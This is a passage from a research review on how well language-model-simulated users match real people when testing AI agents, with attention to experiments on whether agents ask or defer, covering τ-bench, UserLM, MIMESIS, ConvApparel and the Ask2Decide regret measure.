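Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in the User-Sim Index, which gives equal weight to six scores:

Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) ÷ 6

The outcomes score is 100 × (1 − outcome calibration error). The ratings score is 100 × (1 − the average gap between simulated and human questionnaire answers), with the answers rescaled from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, the average of the six scores is (31.5 + 84.4 + 74.6 + 72.4 + 90.4 + 73.7) ÷ 6 = 71.2.

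The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, which is a fairer target than 100. Of the 16.7-point gap, about 7 points come from communication style and nearly 4 from the questionnaire. Only about 5 come from information, clarification and error reaction combined, the parts closest to what a deference experiment depends on. Style has some effect, since a three-word reply usually contains less information than a full sentence, but an agent can learn the same fact from a polite reply as from a rude one. The index therefore probably makes the best simulators look worse for this purpose than they are.

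### Similar outcomes from different behaviour

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It was lower than with people for the four models that other teams had trained to imitate users or characters. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the customer's instructions rather than to greater realism.

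A simulator could match the overall success rate by being too easy on some tasks and too hard on others. The outcome calibration error, a measure that Seshadri and colleagues also used in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), guards against this. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty, meaning how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators, and calculate

error = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |*p*sim(*b*) − *p*people(*b*)|

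where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in bin *b*, *N* is the total, and the *p*s are the agent's success rates in that bin with simulated and human customers.

The calibration error between groups of people was 0.081. GPT-4o had the lowest error in the main results, 0.096, despite its trouble with short and polite turns. In the full list of 31 simulators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure of 0.081 but ranked 28th on the index, with a score of 60.3. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors more like people than any other simulator did, but its calibration error was 0.172.

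This is the study's best evidence for continuing to use simulated users. It also shows that the "easy mode" effect is smaller with some simulators. The calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference in overall success, so a simulator that raised the success rate from 63.6% to 77.8% must have an error of at least 0.142. GPT-4o's error was 0.096, so it can have shifted the success rate by at most 9.6 points. The 14-point inflation is the extreme case, and a careful experimenter could have avoided it by choosing another model.

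Behaviour can differ so much while outcomes differ so little because τ-bench scores the final database, and the order number ends up there whether the customer gives it in the first turn or the sixth. Differences within a bin can also cancel out, as when the agent succeeds on one task with people and on a different task with the simulator. Each group of people had one conversation per task, or about 33 in a bin if the bins were equal. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an error of around 0.08 between two groups that behaved identically. The study therefore can't distinguish the best simulators from people on this measure, but it could have missed a modest difference.

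These figures offer some support for using simulated users to estimate a success rate, but not for using them to estimate how many questions people will tolerate.

### Simulated users as raters

Simulators' questionnaire ratings differed from people's more systematically. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as far from people's as the average simulator's. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, a gap of more than half the scale's range. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. However, it judged task success slightly more strictly than people did.

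People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The people were not necessarily right each time, since they had no copy of the expected database. But a customer who wrongly believes the job is done has no reason to correct the agent, so a simulated customer with a stricter idea of success may object where a person would have ended the conversation.

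### Weak points of the comparison

Word lists measure behaviour crudely. The program counts matching words in every turn, so a customer who writes "I'd like the red one instead" counts as changing approach even if the agent has made no mistake. The Dice coefficient also exaggerates differences in rare behaviour. In a subset of 50 tasks, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8% of their turns and GPT-5-mini asked none, which gives a coefficient of 0 for a difference of less than one turn in a hundred. Zhou and colleagues did find a difference in style without relying on counts of dashes. A separate model trained to recognise formal writing gave the default simulator an average formality of 0.71 and people 0.59.

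In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), tested the behavioural part of the index. They created groups of simulated users with a known defect and checked how often the index scored a sound group above a defective one. Guessing would give 50%. The index managed 55% when every user in the defective group had instructions to approve broken work, and 61% when the users revealed all their requirements at the start, although early disclosure is one of the things it should detect. The index was not designed for the sessions tested, which were long and involved building apps and documents. Even so, a high score would be weak evidence that a simulator is fit for a deference experiment.

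The human data also has problems. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. They could see some of the agent's intermediate steps, which τ-bench's simulated customer never sees. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which participants did not play their part properly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher would have kept. This filtering probably removed some of the least cooperative people, in which case the study understates how much simulators differ from the public.

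A participant paid to play a customer is also unlikely to decide halfway through that returning an air purifier isn't worth the trouble.

### Customers who could walk away

Chen avoided role-play by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of them. Chen cut off a sample of 374 conversations at several points, gave a Claude model the conversation up to that point and the customer's profile, and asked for the customer's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages using the same method.

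| Share of messages | Real non-buyers | Simulated | Real buyers | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Weighing it up | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated customers stayed interested when real people were losing interest, though they did not invent purchases. One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" What the agent did also made a difference. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so an agent that learned from the simulated replies would learn to treat pitching as effective.

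Chen got a similar result with DeepSeek as the simulator, and again with DeepSeek as the labeller, but no person checked the labels. The service is also unusual and has its own conventions for refusing politely. Still, the customers had their own money at stake, and the difference was largest among people who eventually said no. An agent most needs to know when to stop with these people, who correspond to the share *w* in the dental example.

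### Planning tasks and shopping sessions

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, SIGIR-AP 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked an assistant for help planning a trip, a meal, a present or a course of study.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite in tone | 4.71% | 99.84% |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25.05% | 99.62% |
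| Promised to follow the advice | 13.61% | 95.58% |
| Average length of a turn, in tokens (pieces of words) | 37 | 178 |

People mostly gave no feedback. The simulated users' promises to do as they are told are the most awkward of these results for research on deference, because the experiments assume that the assistant defers to the user. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that simulated users treat the assistant as the one who gives the orders.

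Both groups usually asked for a broad plan before going into details, and the assistant's suggestions were about equally useful to both. However, the two sets of conversations were not perfectly matched. The people had 79 different task descriptions and the simulated users had 22. The people talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models, whose replies were less than half as long on average. These differences could explain part of the gap in length, but they are unlikely to explain why one in twenty of the people's conversations were polite and practically all of the simulated users' were.

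*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on online shopping rather than conversation. The models predicted each shopper's next action from the current page and everything the shopper had done so far. The data covered 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, with 230,965 actions by 3,526 people. The best model working from a prompt alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time.

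The figure needs careful interpretation, though it sounds damning. A prediction counted only if it matched the exact button or search words. Lu and colleagues do not report how well one person could predict another's clicks, and that accuracy might also be low. The models read a stripped-down text version of each page, whereas the shoppers saw pictures. The models in the study are also now old.

The direction of the models' errors is more informative than their number. Shoppers ended about 86% of the sessions by closing the window, whereas the models tended to carry on or buy something. The models also rarely revised a search, which people did very often. When one shopper followed a search for "disney gift" with "disney gift card", Claude clicked on a product instead. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models behave this way because they are trained and tested on whether they complete a task.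 Chen found the same failure to leave among the matchmaking customers, and the shopping sessions show that it also occurs without conversation.

A smaller study was more favorable to simulated shoppers. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated twin of each person. The twins matched their originals well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does). That score may overstate the match, because if 82% of the shoppers had bought something, twins that always bought would also score 0.9. As on τ-bench, the simulation matched the final outcome better than the steps leading to it, but here it also usually missed what the person wanted, with only about 2% of pairs choosing the same product.

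### Simulators of late 2026

Stronger models have since succeeded all 31 simulators in the Sim2Real study. Measurements so far suggest that these newer models still make errors in simulating people, though the errors are different.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations for places where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang then compared the user's real next message with the one a simulator wrote. The table gives the share of replies that pushed back for each simulator and for the real users in the same conversations.

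| Simulator | After a challenge | People | After an endorsement | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 19.7% | 25.6% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 21.4% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 21.2% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 21.2% | 7.1% | 9.4% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did, whereas older simulators were criticized for pushing back too little. Luna also objected as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant disagreed. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time if the assistant's position was correct and 58.1% if it was not, compared with 7.2% and 12.2% for people. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user who believed that nothing ever really falls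 into a black hole. The real user kept defending the idea, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

A simulated user like Luna, which objects mostly when the agent is mistaken, could distort a test of whether an agent accepts correction more than politeness does. An agent that gives way to every objection will appear to have good judgment with such a user. The same agent would abandon many good answers with people, because they object almost as often when the agent is right.

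Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to people in one respect. They pushed back more after a challenge than after an endorsement, by a margin close to the human one. Huang concludes that researchers have to check each simulator separately. The study relies on language models for its labels, and one of two alternative judges found almost no difference between Luna and people in their responses to a challenge. The study also used ordinary chats, in which the simulator had no written goal to stick to.

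Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators, some of them built on recent models, with 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on apps, designs and documents. In one session, a person complained that a game overlay was "just like not updating". The simulated version, running on OpenAI's Terra model, told the agent which line of its program was wrong and dictated a replacement. An agent has little need to ask questions when the user supplies the fix, and Terra's turns contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' turns did.

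The simulated user's approval was unreliable too. Given the same request for a YouTube channel package, one agent delivered a logo and a banner, while another delivered only instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". An experiment that counts the user's approval as permission to go ahead or as proof of success would not distinguish between these two agents.

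Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also found that a simulator can behave more like real users yet be worse at ranking agents. The simulator with the most lifelike behaviour overall, built on Claude Sonnet 5, ranked nine agents in an order that matched real users' reactions on about 26 of the 36 possible pairs. A less lifelike simulator built on the older GPT-5-mini matched them on about 30.

Better instructions have not reliably made simulated users behave like people. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer found in *AutoSim* (2026) that changing the prompt can alter surface features such as length while leaving the messages easy to tell from human ones.

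### Agreement among simulators

An experimenter who can't afford human participants might run several simulators and trust the results they agree on. This protects against the quirks of one model, but not against errors that all of them make, and models with similar assistant training are likely to share some errors.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries and compared their answers with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and comparing them only with one another would not have revealed these shared errors.

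The study also offers some support for using simulated users only to compare agents. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it vanished when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's figure from another's. Researchers who test two agents with the same simulated user hope its errors will cancel in the same way. But the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for a single country to 16.6 for a difference between two. Among the differences that the samples were large enough to settle, 64% were still wrong by more than ten points. Errors in conversation may cancel better or worse than this, depending on whether the simulated user's habits suit one agent more than the other.

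## The case for simulators built from records of real users

These differences from people may come from prompting a model to play a user rather than from simulation itself. If so, better prompts would not be enough to remove them, and building the simulator from human data would improve something other than message length that the agent depends on.

### Repairing the prompt

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer compared the two remedies in *AutoSim*, using TREC iKAT, a public collection of search conversations. A strong model playing the searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 in the collection. An automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote the prompt reduced this to 11.0, but it also raised the share of polite messages from 21% to 39%, further from the collection's 12%.

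They then trained a classifier to separate simulated messages from real ones and measured its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 1 means it always ranks them correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The original prompt gave an AUC of 0.88, and no change to the prompt brought it much below 0.85. Showing the model real messages to imitate produced messages of almost the right length, 12.3 words, but a classifier still separated them from real ones with an AUC of 0.94.

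Changing the model worked better. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on real messages from the collection, and the AUC fell to 0.45. In four further rounds, the model wrote several versions of each message, and the researchers trained it again on the versions that the classifier scored as most human. The AUC was also 0.45 after those rounds, so the ordinary training on real messages seems to account for most of the improvement.

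The improvement also affected what an experimenter would conclude about the system under test. The researchers used each simulator's messages as search queries. On the harder of two sets of conversations, searches with the real messages found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the prompted simulator's messages found a relevant passage 57% of the time and the fine-tuned simulator's 14%. The prompted simulator overstated the quality of the search results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the original prompt, and by 0.087 with a prompt that asked for short messages. The fine-tuned simulator overstated it by 0.014. On the easier set, none of the simulators had a detectable bias. An agent whose searches succeed has less reason to ask the user anything, so such a bias could easily hide a failure to ask.

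The evidence has two weaknesses. The "real" messages come from the collection's organisers, not from people searching for something they needed. And the human check does not quite support the conclusion *AutoSim* draws from it. Three annotators tried to pick out the human in 30 pairs of conversations. They were right 28 to 30 times against the prompted simulator, but only 4 to 11 times against the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so an annotator who got only 4 had noticed a difference but mistaken the simulated user for the human.

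Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix a prompt on 50 τ-bench tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after mistakes.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
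| Showed emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changed approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Contained a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Politeness moved closer to the human figure, but most of the other measures moved further from it. The simulated users showed less emotion, even though the prompt told them to express frustration. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The outcome calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, which means the agent's results also became less like its results with people. Zhou and colleagues tested only one prompt on one model, and they say that a better prompt is not ruled out. But the result suggests that describing human habits to a model is a poor substitute for giving it examples of them.

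### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Developers train an assistant to produce the assistant's half of a conversation. Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM, to produce the other half:

1. They took 384,336 distinct English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They split it by user, so that nobody's messages appear in both the training and the test data.
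2. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user was after, leaving out the details. Without this intent, nobody could steer the finished simulator towards a chosen task. With a fully detailed one, the simulator would just repeat it.
3. They cut each conversation into examples. A conversation with two user messages gives three: predict the first message from the intent, predict the second from the intent and everything said so far, and predict a marker that ends the conversation.
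4. They trained a base model, Llama 3 8B, on about a million of these examples. A base model can continue a text but has had no training as an assistant. Starting from the assistant version of the same model gave a worse fit to real users' messages.

Training makes the real messages as probable as possible, by reducing

loss = −Σ log *P*(*u*ₜ | *I*, *c*ₜ)

where *u*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t*, *I* is the intent and *c*ₜ is the conversation up to that point.

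On conversations from a different collection, PRISM, UserLM was far better than the prompted models at recognising when a real user had stopped, with an F1 score of 63.5 against their 1.4 to 15.3. The prompted models showed the same failure to leave that Chen found among simulated matchmaking customers.

Two further tests checked whether the simulator would keep acting like a user. In one, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, which a person who wanted to know would not have. UserLM avoided answering 94% of the time and GPT-4o only 39%. In the other test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and UserLM stuck to its original question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. In a deference experiment, a simulated user who goes along with a wrong suggestion makes the agent's guess look right.

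Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 maths and programming tasks with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% with UserLM. They take the lower figure to be more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with. A simulator can also make a task harder in ways that have little to do with realism. UserLM revealed only about 76% of the information in the intent, against 85% for GPT-4o. Its measured rate of adding demands beyond the intent was 43.8%, against 1.1% for GPT-4o. Some of these demands were harmless, such as a name for a function, but others restricted how the assistant could write the program.

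Real users add demands, but if a simulated user makes up a preference that is not in the hidden goal, the judge may mark the agent wrong for deferring to it.

### Learning the reasons as well as the words

A model can learn how users write without learning what they would decide. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on news comments, book reviews, emails and chats. A language model scored how well the content of each simulated reply matched the real person's. Qwen3-8B averaged 9.5 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 6.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned replies had the right tone but often took the opposite side from the real person, so an agent that asked such a simulated user for permission could get the wrong answer.

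Wu and colleagues therefore trained their own model, HumanLM, to work out the user's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and manner before writing a reply. A second model scored these guesses against the real reply, and the training rewarded good ones. HumanLM's average was 13.2, the best result but still low. In a separate study, 111 people each answered a Reddit post and compared their answer with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the closest 41% of the time, against 31% and 28% for the two alternatives, neither of which was an ordinary fine-tuned model.

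Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, had better evidence about users' reasons because they could use the users' own explanations. Their simulator, which comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, is trained in three stages. The first is much like UserLM's training. The second uses ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. The model learns to write a private thought of this kind before each public message.

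The third stage rewards the model for completing a range of simulation tasks. One task covers 13 difficult behaviours that Phan and colleagues identified in ThoughtTrace, including judging the work by unstated criteria, gradually changing the requirements, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The simulator plays a customer with a given behaviour and talks to a support agent. Its reward depends on whether the behaviour appears, comes at a suitable point, seems natural, and fits the facts of the case. It loses reward if it describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. This stage seems better suited to teaching what an uncooperative answer looks like than how often people give one, since the experimenter selects the behaviour.

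The 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0 on RealUserSim, a test of how closely simulated conversations follow real ones, compared with 80.6 for the best general model, Claude Opus 5. Most of the advantage came from the pacing of the conversation and the flow of information. On τ-bench, an agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer, and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three frontier models did. With purpose-built simulators, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

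That last comparison may be less favourable than it looks. Phan and colleagues describe the agent as GPT-5.5, but 63.6% is exactly the success rate Zhou and colleagues recorded with human customers and GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from that study, part of the 20-point difference may reflect a stronger agent rather than an easier customer. People might also have succeeded more than 63.6% of the time with GPT-5.5. If so, a simulator that matches that figure is too difficult.

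Phan and colleagues also trained agents with MIMESIS and tested them with nine simulated users that were not used in training. These agents did better with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This is evidence that the benefit transfers to other simulators, but no people took part in the test.

### Comparing the range of behaviour

A simulator can match people on average and still leave out groups of them. If a tenth of real users ignore every question, a simulator that always replies briefly could match the average reply length without ever simulating one of these users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such omissions.

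The study took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. For each one, it gave the user's goal to a simulator, which then talked to a fixed assistant. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, including how users made requests, responded, gave background and expressed themselves. The study then converted these descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

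Let *P*(*c*) be the share of real conversations in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × log(*P*(*c*) ÷ *Q*(*c*))

It is large when real users often do things that the simulator rarely does. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives a measure of the opposite fault, behaviour that the simulator produces and people do not. The Jensen–Shannon divergence captures both by comparing each distribution with their average, *M*:

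JS = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. These are some of the results from the 24 simulators:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| HumanLM, fine-tuned | 0.247 | 0.531 |
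| UserLM, fine-tuned | 0.349 | 0.411 |

The two fine-tuned models, with about 8 billion parameters each, match people more closely than a prompted model of similar size does. They do about as well as the best prompted models, which perform better than the evidence on prompting would suggest. UserLM has the best result for writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so the test may overstate how well it simulates users. No simulator matches real users nearly as closely as two groups of real users match each other.

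Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it produced too many greetings and thanks. Mixing simulators helped a little when they had different faults. For writing, conversations drawn at random from Gemini and UserLM had a divergence of 0.401, lower than that of either model alone.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a small version of the direct test that the argument about assistant training lacked. On writing tasks, Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users before assistant training than after it. They call the experiment preliminary, but the result is what one would expect if assistant training is part of the problem.

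The method depends on a language model's descriptions of behaviour, so it would miss anything the descriptions leave out. But people do find the clusters meaningful. When given two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

### A good agent and a bad one

A simulator has to do more than match the records when the agent under test behaves differently from the agent in them. WildChat's users were talking to a chatbot that answered them. An agent in a deference experiment might ask for permission, stop halfway through a task, or refuse to proceed without an answer. The simulator then has to produce reactions it may have seen few or no examples of.

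Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built a test of this ability at Google in *ConvApparel*. They asked 897 paid participants to shop for clothes through a conversational assistant, and collected 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they assigned about a fifth of the tasks to a bad assistant that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched a degraded version of the catalogue. Participants' average self-rated frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and their satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

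The researchers then built three simulators. One had only a prompt. Another looked up the three most similar real conversations at each turn and added them to its prompt. The third was a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human data used for the second and third came only from conversations with the good assistant. The researchers tested all three with the bad assistant and compared their reactions with those of the people who had talked to it. Meshi and colleagues call this counterfactual validation because it concerns how users would have reacted to a different system.

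Both simulators with human data became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator stayed polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman (2026) in Google's summary of *ConvApparel*. Its prompt had told it to leave if it became too annoyed. The change in the two simulators with human data is the strongest evidence for building simulators from records, because copying the training conversations could not have produced it. Real conversations in the prompt had a similar effect to fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is not the only way to use the records.

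Even so, none of the three passed for human. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being real. A much simpler program using only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. So a simulator can react realistically and still be identifiable from its wording.

A language model judged those reactions from the transcripts, which is difficult. Its ratings of satisfaction and frustration had a rank correlation of only about 0.17 with the users' own ratings, and human readers did no better. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants, so the test is more reliable for the direction of a reaction than for its size.

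The study also included only one kind of bad assistant, which was worse at the same job. An agent that keeps asking for approval may do its job well but annoy people by asking so often. A closer test would record people using an agent that rarely asks and one that asks often, fit a simulator to the records from the first, and check whether it predicts when people lose patience with the second.

When there are no human records for a new agent, researchers can still check a simulator against records from an older agent. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) does this with 483 recorded human episodes, testing whether simulated users succeed and fail where the people did. A simulator that fails this check is a poor choice for testing a newer agent, but one that passes may still react wrongly to behaviour the older agent never showed.

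### Lost goals, confused roles and old records

The τ-bench study contains the most awkward evidence against fine-tuned simulators. The four it tested scored 67.2, 62.0 (UserLM), 59.8 and 46.9 (HumanLM) on the User-Sim Index, all below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Compared with people, it gave more identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses (4.8 versus 2.6), and sounded certain ten times as often. However, its reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were.

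This is hard to reconcile with UserLM's good results on keeping to its role and its goal. The reason may be that UserLM was trained on intents that were short summaries without details, while a τ-bench instruction is full of names, numbers, conditions and second choices. HumanLM shows the same split even more clearly. It matched the best models on the range of behaviour in coding chats but came last of the four on τ-bench. It had learned from people giving opinions, which doesn't require getting details such as order numbers right. A simulator's good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, and a deference experiment needs a simulator that can keep to a detailed goal without reciting it.

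Newer models have reduced the problem. Phan and colleagues report that MIMESIS scores higher on the User-Sim Index than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduced UserLM-2.0 and a stricter measure, the share of whole conversations that are valid. The best earlier simulator scored 14.1% on this measure. UserLM-2.0 scores higher and costs $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations still lead it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering the user's goal.

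It is less clear that fine-tuning helps a simulator object at the right moments. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulators criticised the assistant on the same turns as real WildChat users. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 57.3 to 72.1 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 72.4 to 73.8 for one with 27 billion. A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 79.0, although its wording was much less like people's. Gemini also labelled the real reactions and judged the simulated ones, which may have favoured it. But if the result is right, the simulator that sounds most like a user is not the best one for testing whether an agent accepts correction.

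Simulated users can sound like past users and object at the same moments, yet still differ from the users an agent will meet. The records cover only people who used a particular system during the collection period. As assistants improve, people may explain less, trust more or lose patience sooner, and simulated users based on old conversations will keep the old habits until somebody collects newer conversations.

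The records also lack a complete account of what the user wanted, which is the information a deference experiment hides from the agent. WildChat's users never recorded what they wanted before the conversation. GPT-4o inferred it from the finished conversation, so the inferred intent can't reliably include preferences a user never mentioned, and those are often the ones an agent should have asked about. ThoughtTrace comes closer because its users gave their own reasons, but people can report only the reasons they noticed.

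## Whether a reply contains the fact the agent needs

An answer or a correction helps an agent only if it contains information the agent lacked. If the dental practice had four equally likely openings instead of two, asking first would be worth 0.9. Booking one and letting the user object would be worth 0.925 if the user names the right opening, but 0.85 if the user only says no. A simulated user who explains every objection can therefore make asking look unnecessary.

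The three views of simulated users disagree about how closely a simulator's replies must match people's in whether they contain the fact the agent needs. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, Ask2Decide, that is relevant to all three views.

### Planning with facts missing

Ask2Decide has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling machines. The agent gets a short request and the organisation's records. The user, whom Tang and colleagues call the operator, also has a few notes on facts that the records omit or misstate, such as a truck that broke down this morning or a carer's certificate that has lapsed. The tasks contain 235 of these hidden facts. Nearly half change a number in the records, and most of the rest take something out of use, add a rule or change the plan's objective.

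The agent can question the user, run an optimisation solver and submit a plan. If the user rejects the plan, the agent may revise it up to twice. The user sends at most 15 messages. It answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent can't collect every note with one broad question. Pranav M R and colleagues audited their simulator for this kind of leak.

A judge program that knows all the facts gives each plan a loss between 0 and 1. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the cost of plan *x* in problem θ, and *z*(θ) the cost of the best possible plan:

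ℓ(*x*; θ) = 1 if the plan cannot be carried out

ℓ(*x*; θ) = min{1, (*f*(*x*; θ) − *z*(θ)) ÷ |*z*(θ)|} otherwise

A route 20% longer than the shortest possible one has a loss of 0.2. The main score is the loss of the first plan, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, even if it didn't ask any questions.

### What it costs not to know a fact

The solver can also put a number on each hidden fact. Suppose the agent knows a set *S* of the hidden facts but not whether fact *h* holds. It faces one of two problems, θ*S* without *h* or θ*S*∪{*h*} with it, and has to commit to a single plan. The regret of *h* is

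Δ*h*(*S*) = min over *x* of max{ℓ(*x*; θ*S*), ℓ(*x*; θ*S*∪{*h*})}

Each plan has two losses, one for each problem. The chosen plan is the one whose larger loss is smallest, and that loss is the regret. If one plan is best in both problems, the regret is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask.

In the dial-a-ride task, the agent plans door-to-door trips for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The records say vehicle 1 may return as late as 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. A plan that misses the 10:00 deadline has a loss of 1 if the deadline is real. A plan that meets it works either way, but the shortest such plan is 35.3% longer than the shortest plan without the deadline. An agent that cannot ask should meet the deadline and accept a possible loss of 0.353, which is the regret.

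A fact's regret depends on what else the agent knows. The regret of the 10:00 deadline drops to 0.007 once the agent has all the other facts, presumably because they already force nearly the same routes. The regret of an unwritten rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes rises instead. It is 0 for an agent that has only the records, since one of the shortest plans obeys the rule anyway, but 0.141 once the other facts have changed the routes, because obeying the rule then adds 14.1% to the distance.

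Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without it. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. A twin has the same form as a fact that matters, but it concerns a different object and has a regret of 0. Ask2Decide contains 95 twins, and an agent that asks about everything will learn them as readily as the facts that matter.

Regret can be low even when the news is bad. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is 0. The true price of maltose lowers the best possible profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and changes the best blend, but the regret is still only 0.093.

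Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) value questions differently. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, they used a version of the game Battleship and scored each question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the ships' positions. A question about vehicle 2 is a good one by that standard.

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, studied when people ask. In one experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction such as to fetch a pot from "the cabinet". Their ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was more than one cabinet, and were somewhat higher when a mistake would be costly. The researchers model decisions of this kind with expected regret:

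expected regret = Σ *P*(*g*) × (best utility under *g* − utility of the chosen action under *g*)

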